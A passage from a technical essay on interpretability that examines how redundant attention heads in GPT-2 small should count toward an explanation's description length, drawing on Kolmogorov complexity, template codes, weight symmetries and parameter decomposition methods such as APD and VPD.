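An explanation that states only the algorithm does not specify where the copies are or what happens when someone removes some of them. The second gap arises because researchers usually build the alignment as Geiger and colleagues do, defining the translation rule only for states that the group reaches on some input. If someone sets one name mover to zero and leaves the other two alone, the three heads will usually be in a state that no sentence produces. The rule then gives no value for N, so the algorithm makes no prediction. An algorithm can therefore pass every interchange test and still make no prediction for most ablations.

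Defenders of the single count can reply that ablations belong to a different question. This reply fits the framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer a chosen set of causal questions about the network. Different purposes call for different questions, so a network has no single correct explanation, but the best explanation for a given set of questions is an objective matter. "How does the model choose Mary?" and "What will it do without its name movers?" are different questions, and the answer to the first may be shorter.

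The reply works for people who want to know how the intact model solves the task, or whether two models solve it in the same way. It also extends to some questions about ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses an even simpler OR model. Components A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Here too, A alone and B alone explain the intact model equally well, so choosing one is arbitrary. Merging them into a single variable avoids the choice without listing two mechanisms.

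Suppose, as an illustration, that the merged variable is C, with the translation rule "C is 1 if A or B is 1". The algorithm is then "C copies X, and the output equals C", and it gives the right answer for ablations as well:

| Change to the full model | Matching change to the algorithm | Output of both |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | X |
| Set A to 0 | None | X |
| Set A to 1 | Set C to 1 | 1 |
| Set A and B to 0 | Set C to 0 | 0 |

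The algorithm would have one variable however many copies there were, but the alignment's translation rule has to mention each copy. With a third copy, D, the rule becomes "C is 1 if A, B or D is 1", and anyone who forgets D will wrongly predict that setting A and B to 0 turns off the output.

Whether copies lengthen the explanation therefore depends on whether the explanation includes the alignment. One good reason to include it is that the algorithm alone is not specific to any one network. The three steps for finding the indirect object describe GPT-2 small, several Pythia models and a careful human reader equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the stages of an explanation to be "locatable" in the model, and an algorithm without an alignment does not meet that requirement.

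The other reason is that leaving the alignment out of the explanation's length makes the algorithm too easy to find. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that existing methods of causal abstraction can produce explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If complicated translation rules add nothing to the length, one can make almost any algorithm look like a short explanation of almost any network by hiding the complexity in the rules.

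The reply also fails for an engineer who wants to delete a behaviour, because knowing the algorithm does not tell the engineer which heads to edit. For the last step of the indirect object task, the engineer would need at least a list of the eleven known heads. That list is still far shorter than eleven separate descriptions of how a head copies a name.

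## The case for charging a copy its location and its differences

On the middle view, a copy adds to an explanation only its location and its differences from a shared description, which is usually less than the original added. This view measures explanations in bits, and its justification comes from the theory of shortest descriptions.

### The shortest program

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Repetitive strings have low complexity, but most strings do not, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

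The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. If y is an exact copy of x, the program only has to print its input, so K(y|x) is a small constant. If x doesn't help produce y, K(y|x) is about as large as K(y).

The two quantities fit together in a rule for describing a pair:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x) + a small correction.

The correction grows at most with the logarithm of the complexities. It shrinks to a constant if the program for y receives the shortest program for x instead of x itself.

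Let x and y be the weights of two attention heads, written out as bits. Once an explanation has described x, describing y adds K(y|x) bits. Counting every copy in full would add K(y) instead, which is correct if the heads are unrelated, and counting the algorithm only once would add zero, which is nearly correct if they are identical.

The saving, K(y) − K(y|x), is called the mutual information of x and y. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the number of bits of description that two objects can share. It is the same in both directions, apart from the small correction, so the total length of the description doesn't depend on which head comes first. The search methods in Chen and colleagues' experiments had to keep one copy and drop another arbitrarily, whereas a description in bits includes both.

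For n exact copies in a row, the bound is

K(x repeated n times) ≤ K(x) + K(n) + a constant.

It follows from two rules in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, both of which hold up to a constant. First, the shortest description of two things together is no longer than their separate shortest descriptions combined, so describing x and n together takes at most K(x) + K(n) bits. Second, applying a computable operation to them adds at most the length of a program for that operation, and "print x n times" is a short program of fixed length.

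Describing the number of copies, n, takes few bits. K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, where the second term accounts for the bits that mark where the number ends. Without the constant, the bound is about 17 bits for a thousand copies and 29 bits for a million.

### A template, a list of locations and the deviations

Nobody can compute K in general, so a practical measure needs an explicit code. The natural one has three parts: a template (a description written once and reused for every copy), a list of the copies' locations, and for each copy a deviation, which is the information needed to correct the template so that it fits. The total length is

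L(template) + L(locations) + L(deviation 1) + … + L(deviation n).

This is a two-part code in which the template and the locations serve as the hypothesis, and the deviations as the corrections.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, give a way to count the bits that corrections take. They describe a network's activations with short sequences of symbols, and a function turns each sequence into a prediction of the activations in the form of a bell curve. If the curve gives the true value z a probability p(z), then correcting the prediction takes −log₂ p(z) bits, so values farther from the mean take more bits. As with weights, the values have to be rounded first.

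The same way of measuring length works for weights. The template predicts each weight of the copy, and the deviation corrects the prediction. This measure includes the length needed to state how two heads differ. A related method, surprise accounting, also includes the length needed to show that two parts match.

### Eight copies in GPT-2 small

The following calculation is an illustration with made-up correlations. Its template is one name mover in GPT-2 small, whose 196,608 weights (4 × 768 × 64, leaving out a few bias terms) take about 1.57 million bits at 8 bits each.

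Suppose first that all eight backup heads were exact copies of the same name mover head. There are about 3.2 trillion ways to choose eight heads from the 141 that are not among the three name movers, so stating which eight are copies takes log₂ of 3.2 trillion, or about 42 bits. Writing out all eight heads in full would take 12.6 million bits.

Inexact copies are much more expensive. Suppose that the weights of the template and of the copy both follow a bell curve with the same variance, and that the two sets of weights have correlation r. The best prediction of a weight in the copy is r times the matching weight in the template. The errors in these predictions have a variance 1 − r² times that of the original weights. At a fixed, fine precision, the number of bits needed for a bell-curve value falls by half a bit each time its variance halves. The saving per weight is therefore

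½ log₂(1 / (1 − r²)) bits.

| Correlation with the template | Bits saved per weight | Cost of the deviation | Share of a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.53 million bits | 97% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.34 million bits | 85% |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 1.02 million bits | 65% |
| 0.999 | 4.5 | 0.69 million bits | 44% |
| 1 (exact copy) | 8 | 0 | 0% |

A copy of an attention head with a correlation of 0.99 to the original still takes about two-thirds as many bits to describe as a new head. Eight such copies would take about 8.1 million bits for their deviations and 42 bits for their locations. How much copied attention heads lengthen the explanation therefore depends almost entirely on their deviations.

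Eight bits per weight is a demanding standard. It specifies each weight in steps of about a sixtieth of a typical weight, and most of those bits describe small differences between the copy and the template, which an explanation may not need. A looser tolerance, which allows the explanation more error, shortens the description of every head, but it helps close copies most.

Suppose the tolerance is a root-mean-square error of 14% of the root-mean-square weight. The deviations of a copy with r = 0.99 are about that size, so the explanation can leave them out and give only the copy's location. Under the same tolerance, a copy with r = 0.9 takes about 320,000 bits to describe, and an unrelated head takes about 556,000. So a copy with r = 0.99 can take two-thirds as many bits as an unrelated head or almost none, depending on the tolerance.

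How much error is acceptable depends on how it affects the model's behaviour. The finest digits of the weights may matter little. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of five image models to between 4 and 6 bits without a large loss of accuracy.

Locations take up little of the description here because one address covers 196,608 weights. They take up more of it for the small circuits of individual connections that Gao and colleagues found in sparse models, because each node needs its own address. A copy of their quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes. In a made-up model with 100,000 nodes, an address takes about 17 bits, so the 12 addresses take about 200 bits. Listing the circuit's nine connections from scratch takes about 270 bits if there are a billion possible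 weights. The template saves only about a quarter of the bits because a description of the circuit's connections consists mostly of locations.

A short description of the differences also does not guarantee that two heads do the same job. A head could attend exactly as the template does but write the exact opposite to the residual stream. Describing it would take one extra bit ("reverse the sign"), but it would lower the right name's logit instead of raising it. Random noise in the last digits of every weight could take hundreds of thousands of bits to describe and have no noticeable effect. The number of bits measures only how hard a difference is to describe, so whether the difference matters has to be tested separately.

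### Which numbers to compare

For the correlations above to be meaningful, the code must compare products of a head's weight matrices rather than the raw weights. Each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. The first two turn each token's 768 numbers into a query and a key of 64 numbers each. Where the head attends is determined by multiplying queries with keys, so it depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ (the ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places). What the head writes likewise depends on the product W_V W_O.

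Many different matrices have the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both make 6. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, multiply W_Q by M, and let W_K undo the change:

(W_Q M)(M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The raw matrices now look completely different, but the head attends exactly as before. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the corresponding result for values and outputs, and concludes that we can recover only the product W_V W_O from a head's output. GPT-2 also has query and key biases, but *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the attention scores stay the same as long as the biases change along with the matrices.

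Two heads could therefore compute exactly the same thing while their raw weights had a correlation near zero. A code that compared raw weights would encode the second head as new, using 1.57 million bits. A better code would compare the products and have no differences to encode. If it also had to reproduce the raw weights, it could send one 64 × 64 matrix for the queries and keys and another for the values and outputs. That is 8,192 numbers in total, about 4% as many as in a head.

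The products are right for comparing heads but wasteful to send, because each has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, while the two matrices multiplied to form it together have only 98,304 weights. A sensible code would therefore send the two smaller matrices, with M chosen to bring them as close as possible to the template's.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) match the heads of two separately trained models by comparing the heads' products. For each pair of heads, they add up the squared differences between the two attention products and between the two output products, then look for the matching with the smallest total. They first have to rotate one model's residual stream to line up with the other's. Heads in the same model share a residual stream, so their products can be compared without this rotation.

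*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a coarser comparison that is also unaffected by M. Each matrix of a head can read from or write to only 64 independent directions among the 768 in the residual stream. The paper's score measures how much two such sets of directions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 64 for a perfect match. Two random sets score about 5.3. Two heads with perfect scores for all four matrices could still connect those directions differently, but describing this deviation would take only two 64 × 64 matrices, again about 4% of a head.

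This freedom is smaller in many newer models, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), the only changes to queries and keys that preserve attention at every distance between tokens in these models are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of coordinates. For a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64.

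*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that the order of the heads within a layer is also arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs. For the same reason, Theus and colleagues point out, one head can be split into two that attend in the same way, with one producing a fraction α of the original output and the other 1 − α. The two outputs sum to the original, so the layer computes the same function with two heads instead of one. Describing the second head takes the bits needed to specify its location and α.

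### Published measures that discount repetition

Some researchers already measure network size in ways that add little for repeated parts, though for purposes other than explanation. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) wanted to prove that the shortest network that fits some simple data will also do well on new data. They write a network with whole-number weights as a string of symbols, mainly binary digits, commas and brackets. The network's description length is the length of the shortest such string.

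In the notation, (…)\*k means that the string in brackets occurs k times in a row, with k written in binary. For example, sixteen weights of 1 take 32 symbols when written out as "1,1,1," and so on, but only ten when written as (1,)\*10000.

The repetition symbol is needed because translating a short program into a network turns each loop into a long run of identical blocks of layers. One such program tests whether a number up to N is prime, and each of its loops becomes N² + 1 copies of a block. With N = 1,000, that is 1,000,001 copies, a number that takes only 20 binary digits to write. Counting components would multiply the network's measured size by about a million for each level of looping, while the repetition symbol adds a few dozen characters to the description.

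The symbol works only for exact copies that directly follow one another. Name movers 9.6 and 10.0 have other heads and an MLP between them, so the symbol wouldn't shorten their description even if they were identical. Shortening it would require a way to name a block once and refer to it later, as programmers do with functions.

The block decomposition method, which Bakhtiarifard and colleagues build on, gives a discount wherever the copies are. It cuts a large grid of binary digits into small blocks, usually 4 × 4, and looks up the complexity of each block in a table. The table comes from running huge numbers of very small computer programs and recording how often each block appears as output, since simple patterns appear more often than complex ones. The estimate for the whole grid is

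sum over distinct blocks of (complexity of the block + log₂ of its number of occurrences).

A block that occurs eight times adds its complexity to the total once, plus 3 bits to encode how often it occurs. The formula doesn't encode where the copies are, so it gives an estimate of complexity rather than a code from which someone could rebuild the network.

The formula gives a lower total only when a block repeats exactly. If one of the block's 16 digits changes, the formula treats it as a new block. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues round the weights and apply the formula separately to each binary digit, starting with the most significant. This helps a little, because two similar heads can then match in their leading digits even if the later ones differ. But matches quickly become rare as the correlation between the heads' weights falls. As a rough illustration, suppose the leading digit records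 whether a weight is positive or negative. At a correlation of 0.99, about 4.5% of the weights have opposite signs in the two heads, and only about half of the 16-weight blocks match completely. At 0.9, about one block in twelve does.

The method has the opposite problem in large networks. There are only 65,536 possible 4 × 4 binary blocks, while the heads of GPT-2 small contain about 1.8 million blocks for each binary digit. Once nearly every possible block has appeared, a completely new head consists of repeated blocks and adds about as little to the estimate as an exact copy. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call this saturation and warn that it makes the estimate uninformative. A measure can recognise a copied head only if it compares pieces as large as heads and allows for differences between them. Neither the repetition symbol nor the block formula does both.

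### Does the answer depend on the code?

One objection is that the length of a copy's description depends on the code, and people choose the code. Abudy and colleagues, for example, write each weight as a fraction. In their code, 0.1 has a short description because it equals 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1117/50,000. If the two numbers were corrections to a template, a bell-curve code would give 0.02234 the shorter description, because it uses fewer bits for smaller corrections. The code that lists connections one by one describes every copy in full.

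The usual reply is the invariance theorem. A program in one general-purpose programming language can run in any other with the help of a translator, so the complexities of a string in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator, which does not depend on the string. Every general-purpose language can also store a result and reuse it, so an exact copy adds little to the length of a program, and only restricted codes require a full description of each copy.

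However, the constant limits what the theorem can show, because a translator can easily be thousands of bits long. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that the theory is about how complexity grows, and that a statement like "this string has complexity 500" means little. The figure of 42 bits for the locations of eight heads therefore depends on the code used, and another reasonable code might need many more. But any ordinary translator is far too short to account for the gap between 42 bits and 12.6 million.

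A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least m. That short program would need about 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant, which is less than m when m is large. The string would then have a description shorter than its complexity, which is impossible.

Explicit codes can only give upper bounds on K. A researcher can prove that a copy has a short description by writing one down. But if every known code needs a million bits for a backup head, there may still be a pattern that nobody has noticed. Researchers usually can't prove that no pattern exists, either. Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many strings to be incompressible, although almost all strings are. Failing to compress a network therefore doesn't establish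 that it has no shorter description.

### Weights or behaviour

The calculations so far describe weights, but an explanation might only need to describe what the network does. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Structure*, analyse this choice for systems of interacting units that are each on or off. The system's behaviour F is the rule that takes each state of the whole system to the next one. A structural description consists of a structure S, which specifies which units interact, and a rule D, which specifies how. They define the extra cost of the structural description as

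K(S, D) − K(F)

and prove that, up to a constant, it is never negative. Anyone who has S and D can work out F, so a description of S and D is already a description of F. They also prove that if someone could not recover the structure from the behaviour alone, stating it always costs extra.

Spare copies are a clear example of structure that you can't detect from a model's behaviour. In the toy model with two identical chains joined by an OR, deleting one chain from the intact model changes none of its outputs. The shortest description of those outputs is therefore the same for one chain, two chains or fifty. By this measure, the people who count the algorithm once are right that a spare copy adds nothing.

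The result changes if F also includes what the model does after ablations, since the second chain then affects the behaviour.

| What the description must reproduce | Cost of an exact spare copy | Cost of an inexact spare copy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the intact model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outputs with and without ablations | Location | Location, and deviations that change some output |
| Every weight | Location | Location and all deviations |

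Rommens and colleagues argue that a structural description can be worth its extra bits because it shows how the system works and includes claims that people can test. They do not conclude that people should describe only behaviour, since the shortest program for F might be impossible to understand. Listing the backup heads in GPT-2 small adds bits to the explanation, but it provides this kind of structural information.

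Two heads can also be similar in their weights or their behaviour without being similar in both. If heads 9.9 and 10.0 had identical weights, they could still attend to different words, because they are in different layers and so read different inputs. Conversely, two heads with unrelated weights might both copy the right name in every sentence about Mary and John. A code for weights would have to describe the second of these heads in full, while a code for their behaviour on those sentences would treat it as a copy.

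## How parameter decomposition methods charge for copies

Parameter decomposition is a family of interpretability methods that already minimise description length over a network's mechanisms, so their formulas imply how much length each copy adds. The methods split the network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights. The aim is for each part to be simple and for any one input to need only a few parts. The parts are learned, so they need not be attention heads or neurons.

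### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method discussed here, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and look for lists of the same length, called parameter components, with three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the network's weights.
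- Minimality: on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the output.
- Simplicity: the components in use have low rank.

A rank-one matrix responds to one direction of its input and produces output along one direction. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices, but no fewer. Without the simplicity condition, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect decomposition.

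Each training step of APD runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the few components that contributed most and adjusts them so that the second output matches the first. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but it was sensitive to its settings, and each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

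Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works on a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes how VPD starts from rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each inside a single weight matrix. A second network predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 always stays, while one with importance 0 may be removed fully, partly or not at all.

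The model's output has to stay the same for every combination of masks. There are too many combinations to test, so training draws some masks at random and searches for others that change the output most. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents that are important too often, and shrink the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't cover. The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token.

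Testing so many combinations makes explanations much longer. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents on, the probability rises to 0.895. But with the worst masks on the remaining subcomponents, it falls below 0.0005. A list chosen to withstand such masks has 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks still lower the probability to 0.443.

### The cost of a part

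Braun and colleagues derive their objective by counting bits. If there are C components, it takes log₂ C bits to identify one that is active. They add α bits for each unit of rank, to state how strongly each rank-one piece contributed. The description length for one input is then

sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank).

VPD uses nearly the same formula to cluster its subcomponents into groups, which can extend over several weight matrices:

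sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r).

Here k is the number of groups, r is the number of subcomponents in a group, and s is the number of tokens at which the group is important. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is.

The two terms correspond to two imagined recipients of an explanation. Someone who receives explanations for a whole dataset gets the list of groups once, and then needs only an index each time a group is used. Someone who receives the explanation of just one input needs the weights of the active groups, and the description of those weights gets longer as r grows. The value of α sets how much the second recipient matters.

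The formula leaves out the length of the list of groups because the list only has to be described once, so its length per input becomes negligible over a large dataset. This is a serious omission for copies, since the list contains the weights of every copy. The formula measures the length of the explanation for an average input, which can be short even if the description of the whole network is very long.

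In *41*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan raised a related worry with Lee Sharkey, who worked on both methods. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5, and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Each input needs three components, but the explanation contains six. Sharkey replied that the total matters too, and agreed that training should merge components if the network actually uses the same parts for both inputs. But if the network had two copies and used them on different inputs, the same pressure to match its actual parts would presumably keep them separate, and the component count for each input would include only one copy.

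### Copies that are always active together

The costs in this and the next subsection are inferences from the published formulas, and neither paper reports them. They also assume an ideal decomposition, which VPD only approximates, since a long enough search still finds masks that wreck the model's output.

Suppose first that two copies add their outputs, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do, and that removing either one changes the answer. Both copies are then important. If they are always active together, listing them as one group saves an index. The table shows this for 10,000 groups and an α of 8 bits, with the copies in different layers. A head of GPT-2 small counts as rank 256 because each of its four matrices has rank up to 64.

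| What is copied | One copy | Two copies, listed separately | Two copies, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rank-one part | 21 bits | 43 bits | 29 bits |
| A whole head | 2,061 bits | 4,123 bits | 4,109 bits |

The second copy of the head adds 2,048 bits, about 99% as many as the first. Rank grows in proportion to the number of copies, and the formula has no term for how similar they are.

Even the small saving on the index doesn't depend on the parts resembling each other, because two unrelated parts that are always active together would get it too. Filan gave the example of a car whose steering wheel and speedometer both work whenever the car is on. Sharkey agreed that the method needs inputs that use one mechanism without the other to separate the two. When parts overlap only some of the time, grouping them may not lower the total. With 10,000 groups and two rank-one parts that are important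 equally often, grouping lowers the total only if α is below about 60 when the parts coincide 90% of the time, or below about 6.6 when they coincide half the time.

Filan also pointed out that adding up ranks treats two components in a layer as unrelated. Sharkey called this "just something that we're willing to accept", because the aim is to break the network into objects that are as unrelated as possible. He also agreed that if every mechanism is active on every input, APD may return the original network. If a network consists entirely of copies that always work together, APD could therefore return a single component with the network's full rank.

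In VPD's small language model, two subcomponents push towards the same answer, although nobody has shown that they are copies. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponent in layer 3 lowers this to 0.158, removing the one in layer 2 lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. On a log-odds scale, the separate drops are about 1.9 and 1.3, and the joint drop is 3.2, almost exactly their sum. Neither subcomponent compensates for the loss of the other, so an explanation has to include both.

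Copies that work together take many bits to describe because of the rank term, and APD's argument for that term is questionable. A recipient who only needs to know which components to switch on doesn't need a separate number for each rank-one piece. If one number per component were enough, a group of two copies would take 21 bits, the same as a single copy. VPD gives a better reason for the term, because its second recipient needs the weights. But that recipient could reconstruct the second copy from the first copy's weights, as a template code does, and the formula does not account for this.

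### Backups and interchangeable copies

Now suppose that a primary mechanism and a dormant backup can each supply the whole answer, and that the backup fills in whatever the primary fails to supply. VPD's rule about masks gives four possibilities:

| Marked as important | What the masks may remove | Worst possible result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | Right answer | Yes, but it costs more than necessary |
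| Primary only | Backup | Right answer | Yes |
| Backup only | Primary | Right answer | Yes |
| Neither | Both | Wrong answer | No |

The shortest valid explanation includes one mechanism and omits the other. The same table applies to two chains joined by an OR, where both copies are active and either is enough. The rule depends only on what happens under ablation, so an explanation could even list the backup and leave out the primary.

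If the two mechanisms differ in size, listing the smaller one makes the explanation shorter. If one of them does the job imperfectly, listing only that one produces a larger error. In Gong and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers did about as much damage as removing the eight backups, so listing the three would give a shorter explanation. This is only a rough guide, because VPD removes weights, whereas Gong and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads.

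VPD's rule requires that removable parts be removable in any combination, which might seem to require keeping the backups. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains this strictness with the opposite case, two components that cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the rule marks both as important. A looser test that only removed all the unimportant parts at once could miss both.

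The strict rule makes no such difference for a backup once the primary is on the list, because the masks never remove anything marked as important. Wang and colleagues' completeness test does remove parts of the explanation. The two tests therefore give different results on whether to list a backup, even though both ablate many combinations of parts.

APD has a further problem with interchangeable copies because it relies on gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a small change to one copy has no effect when the other fully compensates. Both copies then get a score of zero, and APD may select neither, although the network needs at least one. Braun and colleagues describe a similar failure in attention heads. Once a head attends almost entirely to one token, small changes have little effect, but removing the attention altogether can have a large effect. VPD learns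 the importances and tests them with ablations instead of estimating them from gradients.

VPD's penalty on frequent use can make interchangeable copies look specialized. A subcomponent that is important at s tokens adds s × log₂(1 + s) to this penalty. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a batch need the mechanism. If one copy is marked as important at all of them, the penalty is about 9,970. If one copy is marked as important at 500 of them and a second copy at the other 500, the total is about 8,970. The decomposition could therefore lower its loss by alternating between the copies.

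Faithfulness still requires the sum of the subcomponents to include the backup's weights. If a backup were dormant on every training input, its weights could sit in subcomponents whose importance is zero on all of those inputs, and the count of subcomponents in use would leave them out. Backup heads that have other functions would be counted on the inputs where they perform those functions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defends leaving out inactive circuits in a related case, where a network packs many circuits into the same neurons. Each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and an adversary could choose which ones to remove so that the noise adds up. Strictly speaking, then, the inactive circuits are slightly involved in the output. The paper argues that leaving them out is usually worthwhile, because it makes the description much shorter and affects its predictions only in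 extremely rare cases.

That defence is weaker for backups, because researchers reveal them by deliberately removing the name movers. The paper suggests basing how robust a decomposition must be on which ablations people realistically expect to perform. Anyone who expects to remove the name movers would have to include the backups, and each backup would then add its rank.

### Copies in the same layer

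Attention heads in the same layer add less to the total rank if they read the same directions. A layer stores the query matrices of all its heads as one large matrix, and does the same for the keys, values and outputs. If two heads in a layer are exact copies, their stacked query matrices have the same rank as one of them, because both heads read the same directions. A rank-one subcomponent can therefore serve both heads.

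For example, if name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 were exact copies, the two in layer 9 would have a combined rank of 256, the same as one head. Head 10.0 would add another 256, because the formula sums ranks across layers. Sharkey acknowledges that APD's measure of simplicity depends on layers and is open to a version that does not.

The discount is a poor measure of copying, though, because it also applies to heads that read and write the same directions but connect them differently. Small differences spread over all the weights can also raise the joint rank of two near-identical heads to that of two unrelated ones. VPD could ignore these differences if they had no noticeable effect on the output, which amounts to setting a tolerance. Its clustering formula gives no discount, because it counts the subcomponents in a group without checking whether they share directions.

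In the decomposed language model, every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 spans more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's six heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces this attention in all of those heads. A list of heads would include the behaviour several times, whereas VPD describes where these heads attend with one pair of subcomponents.

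However, the heads are only partial copies of one another. The researchers asked whether the heads carried redundant information, perhaps as protection against noise, and found very little overlap in what the heads read from the recent tokens. The heads also seemed to write largely to different directions. The explanation needs to describe the common part only once, but it still has to cover the different information the heads move.

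The same layer contains two key subcomponents whose functions mostly overlap. Both work with a query subcomponent that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Key 218 responds to "it", while key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both therefore help the model recognise "it is", but only key 485 detects "there is". Key 485 also doesn't respond in some cases where key 218 does, such as to the "it" in "make it probable". Four of the value subcomponents that most often accompany one key also accompany the other, while a fifth accompanies only key 485.

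In VPD, these keys are separate subcomponents. On a phrase like "it is", where both are important, they add two units of rank, just as two keys with unrelated jobs would. The formula cannot count what they have in common once and then add the difference.

### Activations, weights and computation

Another way to apply description length leaves out the mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) scores these dictionaries by description length, where the description identifies the active directions and gives their strengths.

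Copies would add almost no length to such a message. If three name movers all write "Mary" in the same direction, their outputs add up in the residual stream. A dictionary trained on the stream after them could describe the result with one direction and a larger coefficient. The message would be about as long if a single strong head had produced the same output, and a dormant backup would not appear in it.

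Dictionaries can also introduce duplicates that the network doesn't contain. In the comparison with VPD, the researchers trained transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. Larger transcoders used more entries, and many of the extra entries were narrower versions of existing ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even when its capacity increased eightfold. In VPD, a variant that the network doesn't contain would distort the output whenever the masks switched it on, so similar subcomponents are more likely to reflect something in the network than similar dictionary entries are.

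VPD stays closer to the network's mechanisms than a description of activations does, but it describes the weights, which is only a proxy for describing the computation. A copy of a mechanism in another layer doubles the rank, but a description of the computation could state the algorithm once and add that it runs in both layers. Rank can be misleading even within one matrix. In one theoretical construction, eight circuits that share their input or output neurons add up to a single rank-one matrix, and VPD penalizes frequent use in order to separate such circuits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best choices, and describes finding a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem.

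## Whether backup heads are really copies

Every method that counts a copy as adding less length than the original assumes that the copy repeats the original's algorithm. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads in GPT-2 small by their effect on the answer after the name movers were removed, but a head can have such an effect without doing what a name mover does. The head might copy the name, but it might also stop opposing the name, or gain influence only because the rest of the signal got smaller.

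As a rough estimate, if all eight backup heads were exact copies of a name mover, they would add only about 42 bits to an explanation, to locate them. If four were exact copies and the other four had nothing in common with the template, the explanation would need about 24 bits to locate the copies and, at 8 bits per weight, 6.3 million bits to describe the others.

### The eight backups one by one

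Wang and colleagues examined the backups in the intact model with the tools they had used on the name movers. They looked at where each head attends and how strongly its output favours each name.

Four heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers in both respects. Two others, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and write both names. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the logit of "John", the wrong answer. The last head, 9.7, attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying the subjects of clauses, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

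So only half of the backups do the name movers' whole job in the intact model. Heads 10.2, 11.9 and 11.2 copy the names they attend to but do not pick out the right name. A template for name movers might cover what these three heads write, but the explanation would have to describe separately where they attend. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the differences thoroughly, and they compared behaviour rather than weights. Even the four backups that behave like name movers could therefore need long corrections in a code that has to reproduce the weights.

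Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. Heads in a layer work in parallel, so removing the name movers cannot activate 9.0 and 9.7 or otherwise change what they write. If these two heads have more influence after the ablation, it is because later parts of the model treat the same output differently.

### Heads that stop opposing the answer

Part of the recovery comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the right name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these heads, negative name mover 10.7, does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

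The weights support this account. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

They then ablated the name movers on the indirect object task. For every later head, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of the repair due to one head is

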